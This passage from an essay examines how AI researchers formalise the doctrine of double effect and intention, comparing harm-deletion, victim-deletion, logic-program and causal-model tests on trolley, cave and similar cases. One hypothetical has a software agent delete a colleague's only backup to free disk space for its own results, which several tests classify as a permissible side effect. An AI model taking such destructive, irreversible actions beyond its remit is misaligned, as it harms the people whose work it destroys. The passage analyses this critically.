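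A cost makes an act less attractive without forbidding it. In this respect the system resembles the secular version of double effect, but it doesn't check whether a harm is a means or a side effect. If the only plan that saves the five includes pushing the man, a planner that minimises costs will choose that plan, however high the cost of pushing him.

The programmer also has to anticipate the agent's methods when she labels acts. Thomson's bystander could wobble the handrail instead of pushing the man. If the programmer gives −1 to pushing and zero to wobbling, then in the split encoding double effect forbids the push and permits the wobble. She can label wobbling as bad too, but only when someone is leaning on the rail and will fall in front of a trolley. But then she is labelling the act by its effect on the man in this situation, which the test for means was supposed to work out. The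 case of the explorers in the cave raises the same difficulty, because lighting a fuse is not bad in itself either.

### Forbidding a plan if any reasonable encoding condemns it

A more cautious builder could run the test on several encodings and reject the plan if any of them makes the harm a means. The programmer then could not get a plan approved by splitting a fact in two. The push would fail because the harm is a means in the published encoding, whatever the result in the split one.

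The rule's verdicts depend on which encodings count as reasonable. If any encoding that predicts the right outcomes is allowed, the rule forbids far too much. Whenever a single action both serves the goal and does harm, a programmer can merge the needed effect and the harm into one fact, and deleting that fact makes the plan fail. The merged switch is one example. The tactical bomber's plan would fail in the same way if the programmer entered "factory destroyed, neighbours dead" as one fact, and a similar merger would make the hysterectomy plan fail. The rule would then permit side effects only if they came from steps or events that the plan did not need, so it would forbid nearly all the harm that double effect was meant to excuse.

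A stricter standard of reasonableness might require an encoding to include every combination of facts that could physically occur, and to attribute each effect to whatever produces it. This excludes the merged switch, because a trolley can be on the side track without killing anyone. But it also excludes the published footbridge encoding, because a man can be on the track alive, and because the trolley, not the push, kills him. That leaves something like the split encoding, in which the death is a side effect. To rule out the push and allow the switch, a standard has to treat merging a victim's position with his death differently from merging a trolley's position with a workman's death. It could do so because the bystander intends the heavy man to be on the track and has no intentions for the workman, but that distinction comes from Quinn and McMahan's approach, not from the harm-deletion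 test.

The list of encodings would also have to cover different goals. In their 2022 paper, Krarup and colleagues, including Lindner, encode the switch case differently. The variables represent whether the five will die, whether the one will die, and whether the choice is `done`. Pulling the lever and refraining both make `done` true, and `done` is the whole goal. This is enough for the three principles the paper applies, which do not include double effect. But under this encoding no death can be a means, because `done` holds whether or not anyone dies. If we rename the lever-pulling action "push", the encoding also fits the footbridge case, and the heavy man's death becomes a side effect. Double effect would still forbid both pulling and pushing, because `done` has a value of zero and the second condition requires a goal with a positive value.

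A program could instead test a plan under several encodings and refer it to a person when the results differ. This would flag the push, which fails under the published encoding and passes under the split one. But it would also flag the switch, which passes under the published encoding and fails under the merged one. The person would then have to tell the two plans apart without help from the test. Other researchers have tried deleting the victim instead of the harm.

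## Planners that test a plan by deleting the victim

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) proposed the victim-deletion test, which removes the harmed person or thing from the situation and checks whether the good effect still comes about. The footbridge plan fails this test because, without the heavy man, nobody blocks the trolley and the five die, however many facts the programmer used to describe him. The plan can still pass the harm-deletion test, since a programmer can enter the man's death separately from his being on the track.

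### Four conditions on an act

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord work in a logic that can express what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. It describes the world by fluents, which are facts that can hold at one time and not at another, such as the trolley's being at a certain point on the track. A programmer writes the situation and the agent's knowledge as a set of formulas, called Γ, and gives each fluent a number for how good or bad it is. An act complies with double effect if it meets four conditions:

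1. **F1.** Γ does not prove that the agent ought not to perform the act.
2. **F2.** The value of the fluents that the act starts, minus the value of those it ends, exceeds a set threshold when we add it up over every moment to a chosen horizon.
3. **F3.** The agent intends at least one good effect, and Γ does not prove that it intends any bad one.
4. **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good effect.

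F3 concerns what the agent intends, regardless of what it does. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a dog or a human. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only the other car complies with F3.

They also state a fifth condition, that an agent who causes harm would rather not be in the situation. They left it out of the 2017 system, but a follow-up, *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), formalises it and keeps the condition on means unchanged. The fifth condition does not help with closeness, since the bystander on the bridge can sincerely wish he were somewhere else.

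### Removing every formula that mentions the victim

To check F4, we take each harmful fluent and each good fluent that holds later, and go through three steps:

1. List the things that the harmful fluent names. If the fluent is `dead(P3)`, the only thing on the list is the person P3.
2. Remove from Γ every formula that mentions anything on the list.
3. Check whether the good fluent still follows. If it does, the harm is a side effect. If it doesn't, the harm is a means.

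The paper's printed formula does not match this description. It defines ⊗(Γ, θ) as the formulas in Γ that contain no term from the list θ, which are the ones the test should keep. But it then checks what follows from Γ − ⊗(Γ, θ), which contains only the formulas that do mention the victim. In the footbridge case, this would keep the heavy man and remove the trolley, so nobody on the track would die and the push would pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that it fails. The printed formula is probably a slip, and the prose description is the one to use.

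The test also assumes that each thing has only one name. If Γ contains two names for the same man, `P3` and `heavyObject`, removing the formulas about `P3` still leaves a heavy object in front of the trolley. For such cases, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give a longer definition that also removes any formula containing another name that Γ proves refers to the same thing.

### Why the push fails only one condition

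Their versions of the switch and the push put two people, P1 and P2, on the main track instead of five, and P3 is the person who may be sacrificed. Each death has a value of −1, so one death instead of two improves the outcome by 1, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

Γ also contains a formula for the agent's obligation to save P1 and P2. The logic's rules turn an obligation the agent accepts into an intention, so the agent intends that P1 and P2 not die. Nothing in Γ implies that it intends anything for P3, so the push passes F3. This takes the strict reading further than most philosophers do, because the agent does not even intend the collision. The push also passes F1, since nobody has entered a rule against pushing. Lindner and colleagues, by contrast, gave pushing a negative value.

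That leaves F4. In the switch scenario, removing P3 leaves the trolley on an empty side track, and P1 and P2 still live, so P3's death is a side effect. In the push scenario, removing P3 also removes the formula that describes the push, because that formula mentions him. The trolley then hits P1 and P2, so P3's death is a means.

| | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate the scenario without the act | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
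| Time to simulate the scenario with the act | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result of F4 | Passes | Fails |

Checking F1 and F3 for both scenarios took another 0.57 seconds in total. These are very small problems, and the method does not handle uncertainty. The system also builds on first-order logic, which is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every question a programmer might pose. The checks of Lindner and colleagues always finish, though they can be slow.

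### Needing the victim without needing the harm

The two verdicts agree with Quinn's definition of harmful direct agency, which, like the test, does not require the victim's death to help achieve the plan's goal. But Quinn also requires the harm to come from the same involvement of the victim that serves the agent's purpose, whereas the test checks only whether the agent needs the victim for something.

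Suppose the switch is locked, and the workman on the side track has just thrown the bystander his key. Without the workman, the bystander would have no key and the five would die, so the test classifies the workman's death as a means. On Quinn's definition, the bystander's agency is indirect, because lending the key doesn't kill the workman.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge a related weakness. Suppose someone breaks a window by hitting it with a bat. If we remove the bat and the window, the window does not break, so the blow counts as a means. This is correct, but the result would be the same for anything involving the window, because a missing window cannot break. They say that in such cases "the intuitiveness breaks down", though they think the definition still works.

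The test works less well in medicine, where the patient both benefits from the treatment and suffers its side effects. Suppose a drug makes a patient nauseous and, an hour later, comfortable. Without the patient, nobody is comfortable, so the nausea counts as a means and F4 forbids the drug. If the programmer enters the benefit as the patient's not being in pain, the nausea doesn't count as a means and F4 no longer forbids the drug, because once the patient is deleted, nothing in Γ implies that he is in pain.

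The test's result also depends on how the programmer writes the harm. For `dead(P3)`, the test would remove only P3, but for `killedBy(P3, trolley)` it would remove the trolley as well. Without the trolley, P1 and P2 live, so P3's death counts as a side effect and the push passes F4. The test therefore stops a programmer from excusing the push by separating P3's position from his death, but she can still excuse it by including the trolley in the harm.

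### A simpler rule for planners

The same paper sketches how to apply double effect to a planner that uses STRIPS, a standard planning format like the household robot's. It counts one effect as a means to another if one action requires the first effect and a later action adds the second. Lindner and colleagues criticised this definition with their example of the robot serving tea. This precondition test counts too many effects as means, but it also misses some.

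The footbridge plan has only one action, the push. No later action requires the man to be dead, so his death does not count as a means. The same is true of any effect in a one-action plan, because the definition requires both an earlier action and a later one.

Read literally, the definition fails even for the piggy bank. Taking the coin requires it to be loose, but the same action puts it in the robot's hand, and no action follows. Under the definition, then, the loose coin is not a means to having the coin. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord probably meant to include an action that both requires the first effect and adds the second.

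With that change, the loose coin counts as a means, but the death on the track still does not. For the death to count, a programmer would have to enter the trolley's stopping as an action whose precondition is a dead man on the track, even though a living man would stop the trolley just as well. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call these sketches preliminary, but the planner version permits a push that their main definition forbids.

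### Victims who are in the way

The main definition works poorly for what Quinn called eliminative agency, where the victim is an obstacle, because deleting the victim also deletes the problem the agent was trying to solve. If we delete the fat man from the cave, the explorers can walk out, so his death counts as a side effect and the dynamite passes F4. The craniotomy passes for the same reason.

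*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes software that locks a gun unless firing it is ethically permissible. In one simulation, the software lets the police kill a gunman to save four officers, because the shot complies with double effect. Most people will like this result. The paper doesn't explain how the condition on means applies, but victim deletion would give the same verdict, since the officers would be in no danger without the gunman. That reasoning doesn't depend on his having attacked anyone, so it would equally excuse shooting an innocent person who was blocking the officers' only way out of a fire.

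Software agents can easily run into obstacles of this kind. For example, an agent might have to save the results of a long calculation on a full disk, most of which holds a colleague's backup, the only copy of her work.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | backup on disk | backup lost, space free |
| Save | space free | results saved |

The agent deletes the backup, which frees disk space, and then saves its results. The victim-deletion test removes the backup and everything that mentions it, including the fact that it takes up space. The disk then has room and the agent can still save its results, so the test classifies the loss of the backup as a side effect. The other tests give the same result. If we delete only the fact that the backup is lost, the space is still free. Saving also requires free space, not the loss of the backup.

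This result assumes that Γ computes the free space from the files on the disk. If Γ only records that the disk is full, then when the test removes the backup, it also removes the only action that could have freed any space. The agent cannot save its results, so the loss of the backup counts as a means. The first encoding is more accurate, but under it the test does not count the loss as a means.

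In a variant, the disk has plenty of room, but the agent needs a licence key stored inside the backup and can extract it only by destroying the file. Without the backup there is no key, so the loss is a means and F4 forbids it. The colleague loses the same work in both cases and would hardly care which one she was in. Quinn's definition treats the two cases alike, provided we count what the agent does to her file as something it does to her.

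One possible repair is to keep the victim and remove only the agent's actions whose descriptions name the victim. Without the push, the heavy man stays on the bridge and the five die, so the push fails the test. Without the deletion, the disk stays full, so that plan fails too. Throwing the switch passes because its description does not name the workman. But the result depends heavily on how the programmer describes the actions. "Clear the largest file" does not name the backup, and "light the fuse" does not name the man in the opening, so both plans pass.

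### The tests side by side

The table shows the results of the tests in four cases. "Fused" means the programmer enters the harm and whatever else happens to the victim as a single fact, as Lindner and colleagues did with the heavy man. "Separate" means she enters them as different facts. The victim-deletion column assumes that she names only the victim when entering the harm, and that the free space depends on the files.

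| Case | Harm deletion, fused | Harm deletion, separate | Victim deletion | Precondition test, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |
| Footbridge | Means | Side effect | Means | Side effect |
| Loop | Means | Side effect | Means | Side effect |
| Backup deleted for space | Means | Side effect | Side effect | Side effect |

In the loop case, deleting the man makes the plan fail, but deleting only his death does not. Harm deletion with fused facts gives the verdicts that most defenders of double effect want in the other three cases as well, but only because the programmer has chosen which facts to fuse. She could just as easily fuse the wrong ones, as in the merged encoding of the switch.

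This choice has caused trouble in a working system. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home that has to get people out of a fire at night by turning on the lights and telling them to leave. The programmers gave having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and gave people's safety a value of 10. The program looks for means much as harm deletion does. With the lights off, people cannot see and do not leave, so the program counted having the lights on as a harmful means and ruled out turning them on.

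The developers had not expected this and could not agree on what to do about it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards modelling electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on. If we delete that consequence, the lights stay on and everyone gets out. This is sensible, but a programmer could excuse the push in the same way, by making the man's death a further consequence of his being on the track, and the formal test cannot distinguish the two changes.

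The developers could not avoid the problem so easily with victim deletion. As long as the cost mentions the lights, the test removes the lights along with the cost, and nobody can see the way out. Removing both makes the test harder to evade in the footbridge case, but it would also keep the smart home from evacuating anyone at night.

### The claim about triple effect

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that their version of double effect "subsumes" Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which they describe as allowing harm as a means if the agent does not explicitly intend it. This is correct in one sense, because F1 to F3 together forbid intended harm but not harm as a means. They therefore amount to triple effect as the paper describes it, and any act that also passes F4 satisfies both doctrines.

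But the push passes F1 to F3, so dropping F4 to permit turning the trolley in the loop case also permits pushing the man off the bridge, which Kamm forbids. To get her verdicts, a programmer would have to include a formula representing the bystander on the bridge as intending to harm the man, and omit it for the bystander at the loop. Kamm's critics deny that the two bystanders' intentions differ in this way, so the programmer would have to settle that dispute before running the program. The paper simulates only the switch and the push, not the loop.

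### Logic programs for the trolley cases

Few researchers have turned the doctrine of double effect into software. Woodgate and Ajmeri's *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022) reviews 60 papers on ethical principles in computer science and lists three that apply the doctrine, one each by Lindner and colleagues, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, and Berreby and colleagues. It omits an earlier attempt, Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, which covers six trolley cases.

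Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a logic program, a set of if-then rules, for each case. In the footbridge program, one rule classifies a killing as intentional if a human being stops the train, and as unintentional if an inanimate object does. Another rule excludes every intentional killing, and the program then selects the remaining option with the fewest deaths. If a man and a rock are both on the bridge, the program chooses shoving the rock.

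To model triple effect, the program changes which outcomes count as intentional killings. If the man is already standing on the loop, the program gives the outcome one label and allows the agent to turn the trolley. If the loop is empty and the agent shoves a man onto it, the program gives the outcome a different label and forbids the action. This matches Kamm's verdicts, but it reduces her distinction to a choice between two labels.

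Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015), in *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, object that such a program is simply "told" whether a killing is intentional. This is slightly overstated for the footbridge program, which checks whether a human body stops the train, a condition close to Quinn's. But the program for the switch case labels the killing unintentional without checking anything, and the programmer has to write new rules for each case.

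Berreby and colleagues describe the trolley world without moral labels and have the program identify the means by tracing which events cause or prevent others. An event is undesirable if it directly takes away something a person has a right to, such as life. An act is impermissible if it leads to an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event or brings about a desirable one. After the push, the train's crash into the man kills him and stops the train, which prevents the crash with the five. The program therefore forbids the push, although Berreby and colleagues treat pushing as neutral in itself. It permits the switch, because turning the train saves the five and the crash on the side track prevents nothing.

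This method also handles the cave case. If one explosion kills the fat man and clears the opening, the program would forbid it, because the explosion is an undesirable event that prevents the explorers from drowning. But if one explosion destroys the factory and kills the families next door, the program would forbid tactical bombing too. The program treats all of an event's direct effects together, so its verdict depends on how the programmer divides what happens into events. She could split the crash into a collision that stops the train and a death that follows from it. The program would then permit the push, because the collision would violate no right on her list and the death would prevent nothing. She could avoid this by adding a right not to be struck by a train, much as Mikhail used battery instead of killing.

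Berreby and colleagues combine the conditions on means and on intention into a single set of rules, because they consider using an event as a means equivalent to intending it. Kamm denies this equivalence, so the program cannot represent triple effect. Berreby and colleagues leave triple effect for future work, once they have found a way to express an agent's intentions.

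## Logics and causal models of what an agent intends

A program like that of Berreby and colleagues needs a rule for working out what an agent intends before it can include intentions. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a logic of intention that prompted a lot of later work in AI. Their classic example is a patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled, knowing that it will hurt but not intending the pain.

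Under a simple closure rule, anyone who intends one thing and knows that it will bring about another intends both. This rule wrongly implies that the patient intends the pain. But in a logic with no closure rule, the explorers in the cave can intend to blow a man to pieces without intending to kill him. For a logic of intention, the closeness problem is the question of which inferences to allow.

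### Why the patient seems to intend the pain

Logicians usually represent an intention by a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The set contains the worlds in which the agent gets what she intends, and she intends whatever is true in all of them. Suppose a dental patient intends to get a filling and is sure it will hurt. If the set includes only worlds she thinks possible, she is in pain in all of them, so the logic implies that she intends to be in pain.

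Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, list four closure rules that cause this trouble. Each says that someone who intends p also intends q, provided that:

1. p logically entails q;
2. p entails q necessarily, or as far as the agent knows;
3. p and q are logically equivalent; or
4. p and q are equivalent necessarily, or as far as the agent knows.

In logics of belief, one can defend similar rules as an idealisation, since a perfect reasoner would believe everything that follows from her beliefs. Khaitovich and Özgün reply that this defence does not work for intention, because the patient does not intend the pain however well she reasons.

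These rules fail in the trolley cases for the same reason as the near-certainty criterion. A victim who is sure to die is dead in every world the agent aims at, whether the agent pushes him or turns a trolley towards him.

### Intentions as answers to a question

Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein proposed in 2023 that an intention is an answer to the question of what to do. They divide the possible worlds into the options the agent is considering, and an intention must select one or more of these options. Someone deciding whether to get to the railway station by bus, by tram or on foot can intend to take either the bus or the tram, because they leave from the same stop.

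This blocks many unwanted inferences, but it has trouble with statements that are true in exactly the same worlds. In the version of the cave story where the fat man's head is outside, he dies if the explorers light the fuse and lives if they don't. Among the outcomes they think possible, "we light the fuse" and "he dies" are therefore true in the same worlds. In Beddor and Goldstein's first version, anyone who intends one intends the other. But by the same reasoning, anyone who intends to throw the switch intends the workman's death. Their second version compares what statements are about, but it cannot distinguish two basic statements that are true in the same worlds.

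Khaitovich and Özgün think a logic should be able to separate them. They imagine a ticket clerk at a station with two platforms, where a train leaves each platform every hour. A customer asks for train (2;13), and the clerk looks through a pile of 48 tickets for the right one. He knows that this train leaves platform 2 at 13:00, but he intends only to hand over the ticket with that number, since the platform and the time have nothing to do with his task.

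A theory that can treat statements differently even when they are true in exactly the same worlds is called hyperintensional. To get one, Khaitovich and Özgün treat a decision problem as a basic object instead of a division of worlds, and let the modeller specify which statements help to solve which problems. An agent then intends that p if and only if:

1. p is true in every world where her intentions are satisfied, and
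2. p is at least a partial solution to the problem she is working on.

The second condition invalidates all four closure rules. Khaitovich and Özgün keep three principles that they think rational planning needs. An agent never intends both p and not-p. She intends p and q together if and only if she intends each of them. If she intends p, and p necessarily brings about q, she also intends q, provided that q is a partial solution to her problem. Some philosophers reject the principle about combining intentions because it pushes an agent towards a single intention covering everything she plans to do.

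### Does the logic separate blowing up from killing?

Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their logic drops the old rules by constructing a small model with two decision problems and a third that combines them. The model also fits the cave if the first problem is how to clear the opening and the second is what happens to the fat man. "He is blown to pieces" helps to solve the first, and "he dies" helps to solve the second. Explorers working only on the first problem intend to blow him to pieces but not to kill him. If they are working on the combined problem, the restricted closure rule applies and they intend both.

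The logic therefore allows either answer, and the modeller chooses between them by deciding which problem the explorers are working on. Khaitovich and Özgün give two general reasons why an agent might not intend a consequence of what she intends. She may not know about it, just as a vegan may not intend to avoid cysteine because she has never heard of it. Or she may believe she has no control over it. In one of their examples, a citizen pays her taxes knowing that the monarch will spend the money on ceremonies, but she cannot stop him.

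Neither reason helps the explorers, who know that dynamite kills and can keep the man alive by leaving the fuse unlit. The bystander at the switch also knows about the workman and controls whether he dies. The only remaining reason is the one behind the story of the clerk, that some facts lie outside the agent's task. The explorers can claim this about the man's death as easily as the bystander can about the workman's.

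In this logic, a statement and its negation always bear on the same problems, which also has an awkward consequence. If an explorer makes the man's survival part of what she has to decide and then lights the fuse, she intends his death, but an explorer who lights it without ever thinking about his life does not. A bystander who agonises over the workman before turning the trolley would likewise intend his death. Khaitovich and Özgün could reply that an agent can consider an effect without making it part of her problem, but they would then have to explain what makes an effect part of her problem.

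### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Other researchers infer intentions from an agent's preferences. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) represent a situation with a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. We can override an equation and set its variable directly. For example, we can suppose that the trolley hits the heavy man although nobody pushed him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent assigns a utility to each complete outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

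Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if he would have had no reason to act had the outcome been going to happen anyway. More exactly, an agent who performs action *a* intends to affect a variable if it belongs to some set of variables *O* that meets two conditions. The first is:

Σ Pr(*s*) · u(*s*, *a*) ≤ max Σ Pr(*s*) · u(*s*, *a*′, *O* = *O*ₐ)

Each sum runs over the situations *s* that the agent thinks possible, weighted by their probability, and *u* is his utility. The left side is his expected utility from doing *a*. The right side is the expected utility he could get from the best alternative *a*′ if the variables in *O* still took the values that *a* would have given them. The second condition is that no smaller subset of *O* satisfies the inequality. This keeps side effects out, because an irrelevant variable can't belong to *O* if the inequality holds without it.

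An agent who intends to affect a variable intends a particular value of it if he thinks that his action could produce that value and that no other value it could produce would be better. A surgeon who performs a risky operation therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she does not intend the patient's death if he dies.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply the definition to the switch and the loop. The same calculation can be done for the footbridge. Suppose the bystander loses 1 unit of utility for each death and 0.1 for the effort of pushing. If he pushes, one person dies and his utility is −1.1. If he does not, five die and it is −5. To test whether he intends some part of what happens, we hold that part fixed as it would be if he pushed, and work out the utility of not pushing. If the result is −1.1 or more, he no longer has a reason to push, so he intends that part.

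| Model of the push | Held fixed | Utility of not pushing | Does he intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The push kills him, and his death stops the trolley | Death | −1 | Yes |
| The push gets him hit, and the hit both kills him and stops the trolley | Hit | −1 | Yes |
| | Death | −6 | No |
| The push puts an obstacle on the track, which stops the trolley and also results in the man being hit and killed | Obstacle | −1 | Yes |
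| | Hit | −6 | No |
| | Death | −6 | No |

The three models have the same story and preferences, but the bystander intends to kill the man in the first, intends only that the trolley hit him in the second, and intends only to block the track in the third.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner get the first two results for the loop case and conclude that intention is "very much model dependent". They suggest using the first model if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. This is close to Bennett's test of what an ordinary person can conceive, except that it depends on the agent's own imagination. A bystander who has read about people surviving such collisions would therefore have a better excuse than one who hasn't.

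The choice of variables also matters in harmless cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who values good grades and a job equally and would study for either one alone. In the simplest model, good grades lead to the job, so holding the grades fixed is enough to stop her studying, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. If the modeller adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and the student values that feeling instead of the grades, the definition implies that she does intend to get the job.

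The result also depends on which alternatives we compare the action with. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If we compare this with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If we compare it with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner often compare the action with doing nothing, but they allow other alternatives, such as the action that society expects.

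### A bomb on a plane

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, tested Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition on a well-known legal example in which a man blows up his own plane to collect the insurance, killing everyone on board. By their definition, he intends the explosion and the payout but not the deaths, since he would still plant the bomb if the passengers were going to die anyway. The bomber makes the same claim in his defence. Ashton adds that the definition requires assigning utilities to combinations that make little sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded.

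In English law, jurors may infer that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result from what he did and he knew this. Ashton turns this into a closure rule, under which an agent "obliquely" intends a side effect if its probability exceeds some threshold, either given the action or given that the action achieves what the agent wanted. The second condition covers a bomber whose bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding. The deaths are unlikely, but they are certain if he gets the money he wants.

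Replacing closeness with a probability makes the rule easy to apply. It also stops killers from excusing themselves by pointing to their real aim, as Ashton wants. But like the criterion of near-certainty, it counts both the bystander at the switch and the one on the bridge as intending a death.

### Later causal definitions

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the basic idea of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition and repair two faults. In their example, a program recommends videos and gains utility whenever the user watches. It gains the most if the user falls asleep with the app running, but it cannot cause this. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends the user to watch only in that case, because that is its best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues consider each outcome in each situation separately, so the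 program intends the user to watch where its recommendation makes a difference.

They prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if, in the agent's own causal model, the decision causes the outcome and the outcome affects something the agent values. Because the bystander on the bridge cares about the man, this condition can't rule out that the bystander intends the man's death. Settling that requires the calculation, which gives the same results as before for the three models of the push.

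Other researchers have taken up both definitions. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition to situations with several agents, and *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone.

Watching someone act does not reveal which effect he was after, because all the effects of an action happen together. In *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024), Dario Compagno proposes blocking one effect and seeing whether people still act. If athletes train just as hard when we ban them from competitions, they were not training for medals. Likewise, a bystander does not intend the heavy man's death if he would push him even if the man wore armour that was sure to save him.

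Ward and colleagues test whether an agent intends an effect by supposing that the effect is guaranteed, whereas Compagno supposes that it is blocked. The two tests can disagree. In Kamm's example, a host throws a party for fun, counting on her friends to feel indebted and clean up. If they would feel indebted with or without a party, she would still throw one for the fun, so by Ward and colleagues' test she does not intend their indebtedness, which is also Kamm's view. Compagno's test works like the Counterfactual Test that Kamm rejects, and counts the indebtedness among the host's reasons. But Ward and colleagues' test does not support Kamm's view of the loop case, because the bystander would not turn the trolley if the collision were certain to happen and save the five anyway.

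Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural definition, under which an agent intends an outcome if it changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed. Testing this by experiment still leaves the modeller with a choice, because the experimenter has to decide which outcome to guarantee. The experimenter must also be able to guarantee it without changing anything else that matters to the agent. We could guarantee the heavy man's death without a collision, but it is hard to see how anyone could guarantee that a man is in pieces without also guaranteeing that he is dead. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires the observer's causal model to match the agent's.

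### Leaving the agent's mind out

Howard Nye thinks it is a mistake to focus, as all these definitions do, on what the agent has in mind. In *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, he imagines that you can save either five drowning swimmers or your rival. Some mind-readers will also rescue a child, but only if you save the five partly with the intention that your rival die. Your rival will drown whether or not you have that intention. If it is wrong to act with the intention that someone die even when this saves one more life, you would have to refuse to meet the mind-readers' condition, and Nye thinks it would be monstrous to explain this to the child's parents.

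The example is a good objection to any view on which the intention itself makes the act wrong. It is less effective against Quinn's view, because your rival's drowning does not help rescue anyone.

Nye's own version of double effect concerns what causes what, regardless of what the agent believes or wants. When an act benefits some people at the expense of others, he says, the benefit counts less in favour of the act. He compares this to a promise made under duress, where the duress gives you no reason to break the promise but weakens your reason to keep it. Pushing the heavy man is wrong simply because he will die, and saving the five is too weak a reason to outweigh that.

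Nye's view avoids a problem with treating the use of harm as a reason against acting. Suppose you can save two swimmers or one, and if the one drowns, doctors will use his organs to save three other people. It would be absurd if saving the two became wrong because the one's death also did some good. Nye's view gives little weight to saving the three, but saving two people instead of one still justifies the choice.

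He does not claim that this solves the closeness problem, and he calls it "preposterous" to say that the collision constitutes the heavy man's death. He suggests that when we save some people by ensuring events that cause harm to others, we benefit those we save at the others' expense.

On that definition, the choice of variables does not change the verdict on the push. In each of the three models in the table, whatever stops the trolley either is the man's death or leads to it. The agent also cannot change the verdict by describing the victim as a mammal or a collection of molecules, because his description plays no part in the test. If only what happens in the world matters, nobody has to decide whose model to use.

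But the trolley's move onto the side track also saves the five and kills the workman. Nye accepts this result. He doubts that anyone should turn the trolley, and compares turning it to driving over a trapped person on the way to rescue five others. To permit turning the trolley, one could separate its leaving the main track, which saves the five, from its entering the side track, which kills the workman. Whether these are two events or one again depends on which variables are used. Nye also mentions Quinn's definition, which does permit turning the trolley, as a promising alternative, and leaves a detailed solution to others.

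### Rules for choosing the variables

Researchers who study causal models have long known that their results depend on which variables they choose. According to *Causes and Explanations*, the choice of model is ultimately subjective and depends partly on what the model is for. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) says that choosing the variables fixes the language of the discussion, and that the formalism cannot determine which model is right, though it can make the differences between models explicit. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) defends several considerations that make the choice less arbitrary, but concedes that they "will not usually suffice to single out one choice of variables".

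The considerations still exclude some models. *Discovering Agents* (2022) gives advice that we can apply directly:

1. It should be clear how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it.
2. The values of a variable should cover every possible outcome and exclude one another.
3. The variables should be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

In the first model in the table, the man's death stops the trolley. If the variable records only whether he is dead, the equation is false, because the trolley would not stop if he died of a heart attack on the bridge. If its values are "alive on the bridge" and "dead on the track", the variable breaks the second rule, because he could be alive on the track. The footbridge encoding by Lindner and colleagues would also break this rule.

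The third model treats the obstacle and the man as separate variables, but they are not independent, because the man is the obstacle and the trolley cannot hit one without hitting the other. That leaves the second model, in which the bystander intends the collision but not the death. The rules therefore support the strict reading, at least in the bridge case. This is enough for Quinn and Mikhail, who need only an intended involvement or battery, but it does not support the view that the push is wrong because the bystander intends to kill.

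In the cave case, the same rules support the other side. A man cannot be in pieces and alive at the same time, so "in pieces" and "alive" must belong to a single variable, whose values might be "whole and alive", "whole and dead" and "in pieces". The explorers clear the opening by blowing the man to pieces. If the model includes that step, they intend a state that no living person can be in. The rule of independence thus gives much the same results as William FitzPatrick's criterion of constitution, and it likewise fails to connect the heavy man's death to the collision.

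A modeller can still avoid this result by dating the variables. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) mentions models with a separate variable for whether a bottle shatters at each moment, and notes that the story does not determine which variables to use. As Bennett pointed out, "in pieces at noon" does not logically rule out "alive at one o'clock", because God could reassemble the man in between. So the two facts can be separate variables, and the explorers need only the first. We could prevent this by requiring variables to be independent in practice as well as in logic. But if the workman cannot get off the side track, he cannot be alive at one o'clock if the trolley is there at noon. We would then have to combine those facts into one variable too, and the bystander at the switch would count as intending to kill him.

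## Agents whose plans are learned or written in words

The tests so far start from a description of the plan, either a list of actions or a set of equations for what the agent expects. Many current AI systems have neither. Some learn to act by trial and error and never store a plan, and others write their plans in ordinary sentences.

### A robot that learned to smash the bank

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule that selects an action in each state, to collect more reward. Some programs use a model of the world to look ahead before they act. A model-free program has no such model. Once trained, it performs the action its policy selects for its current state.

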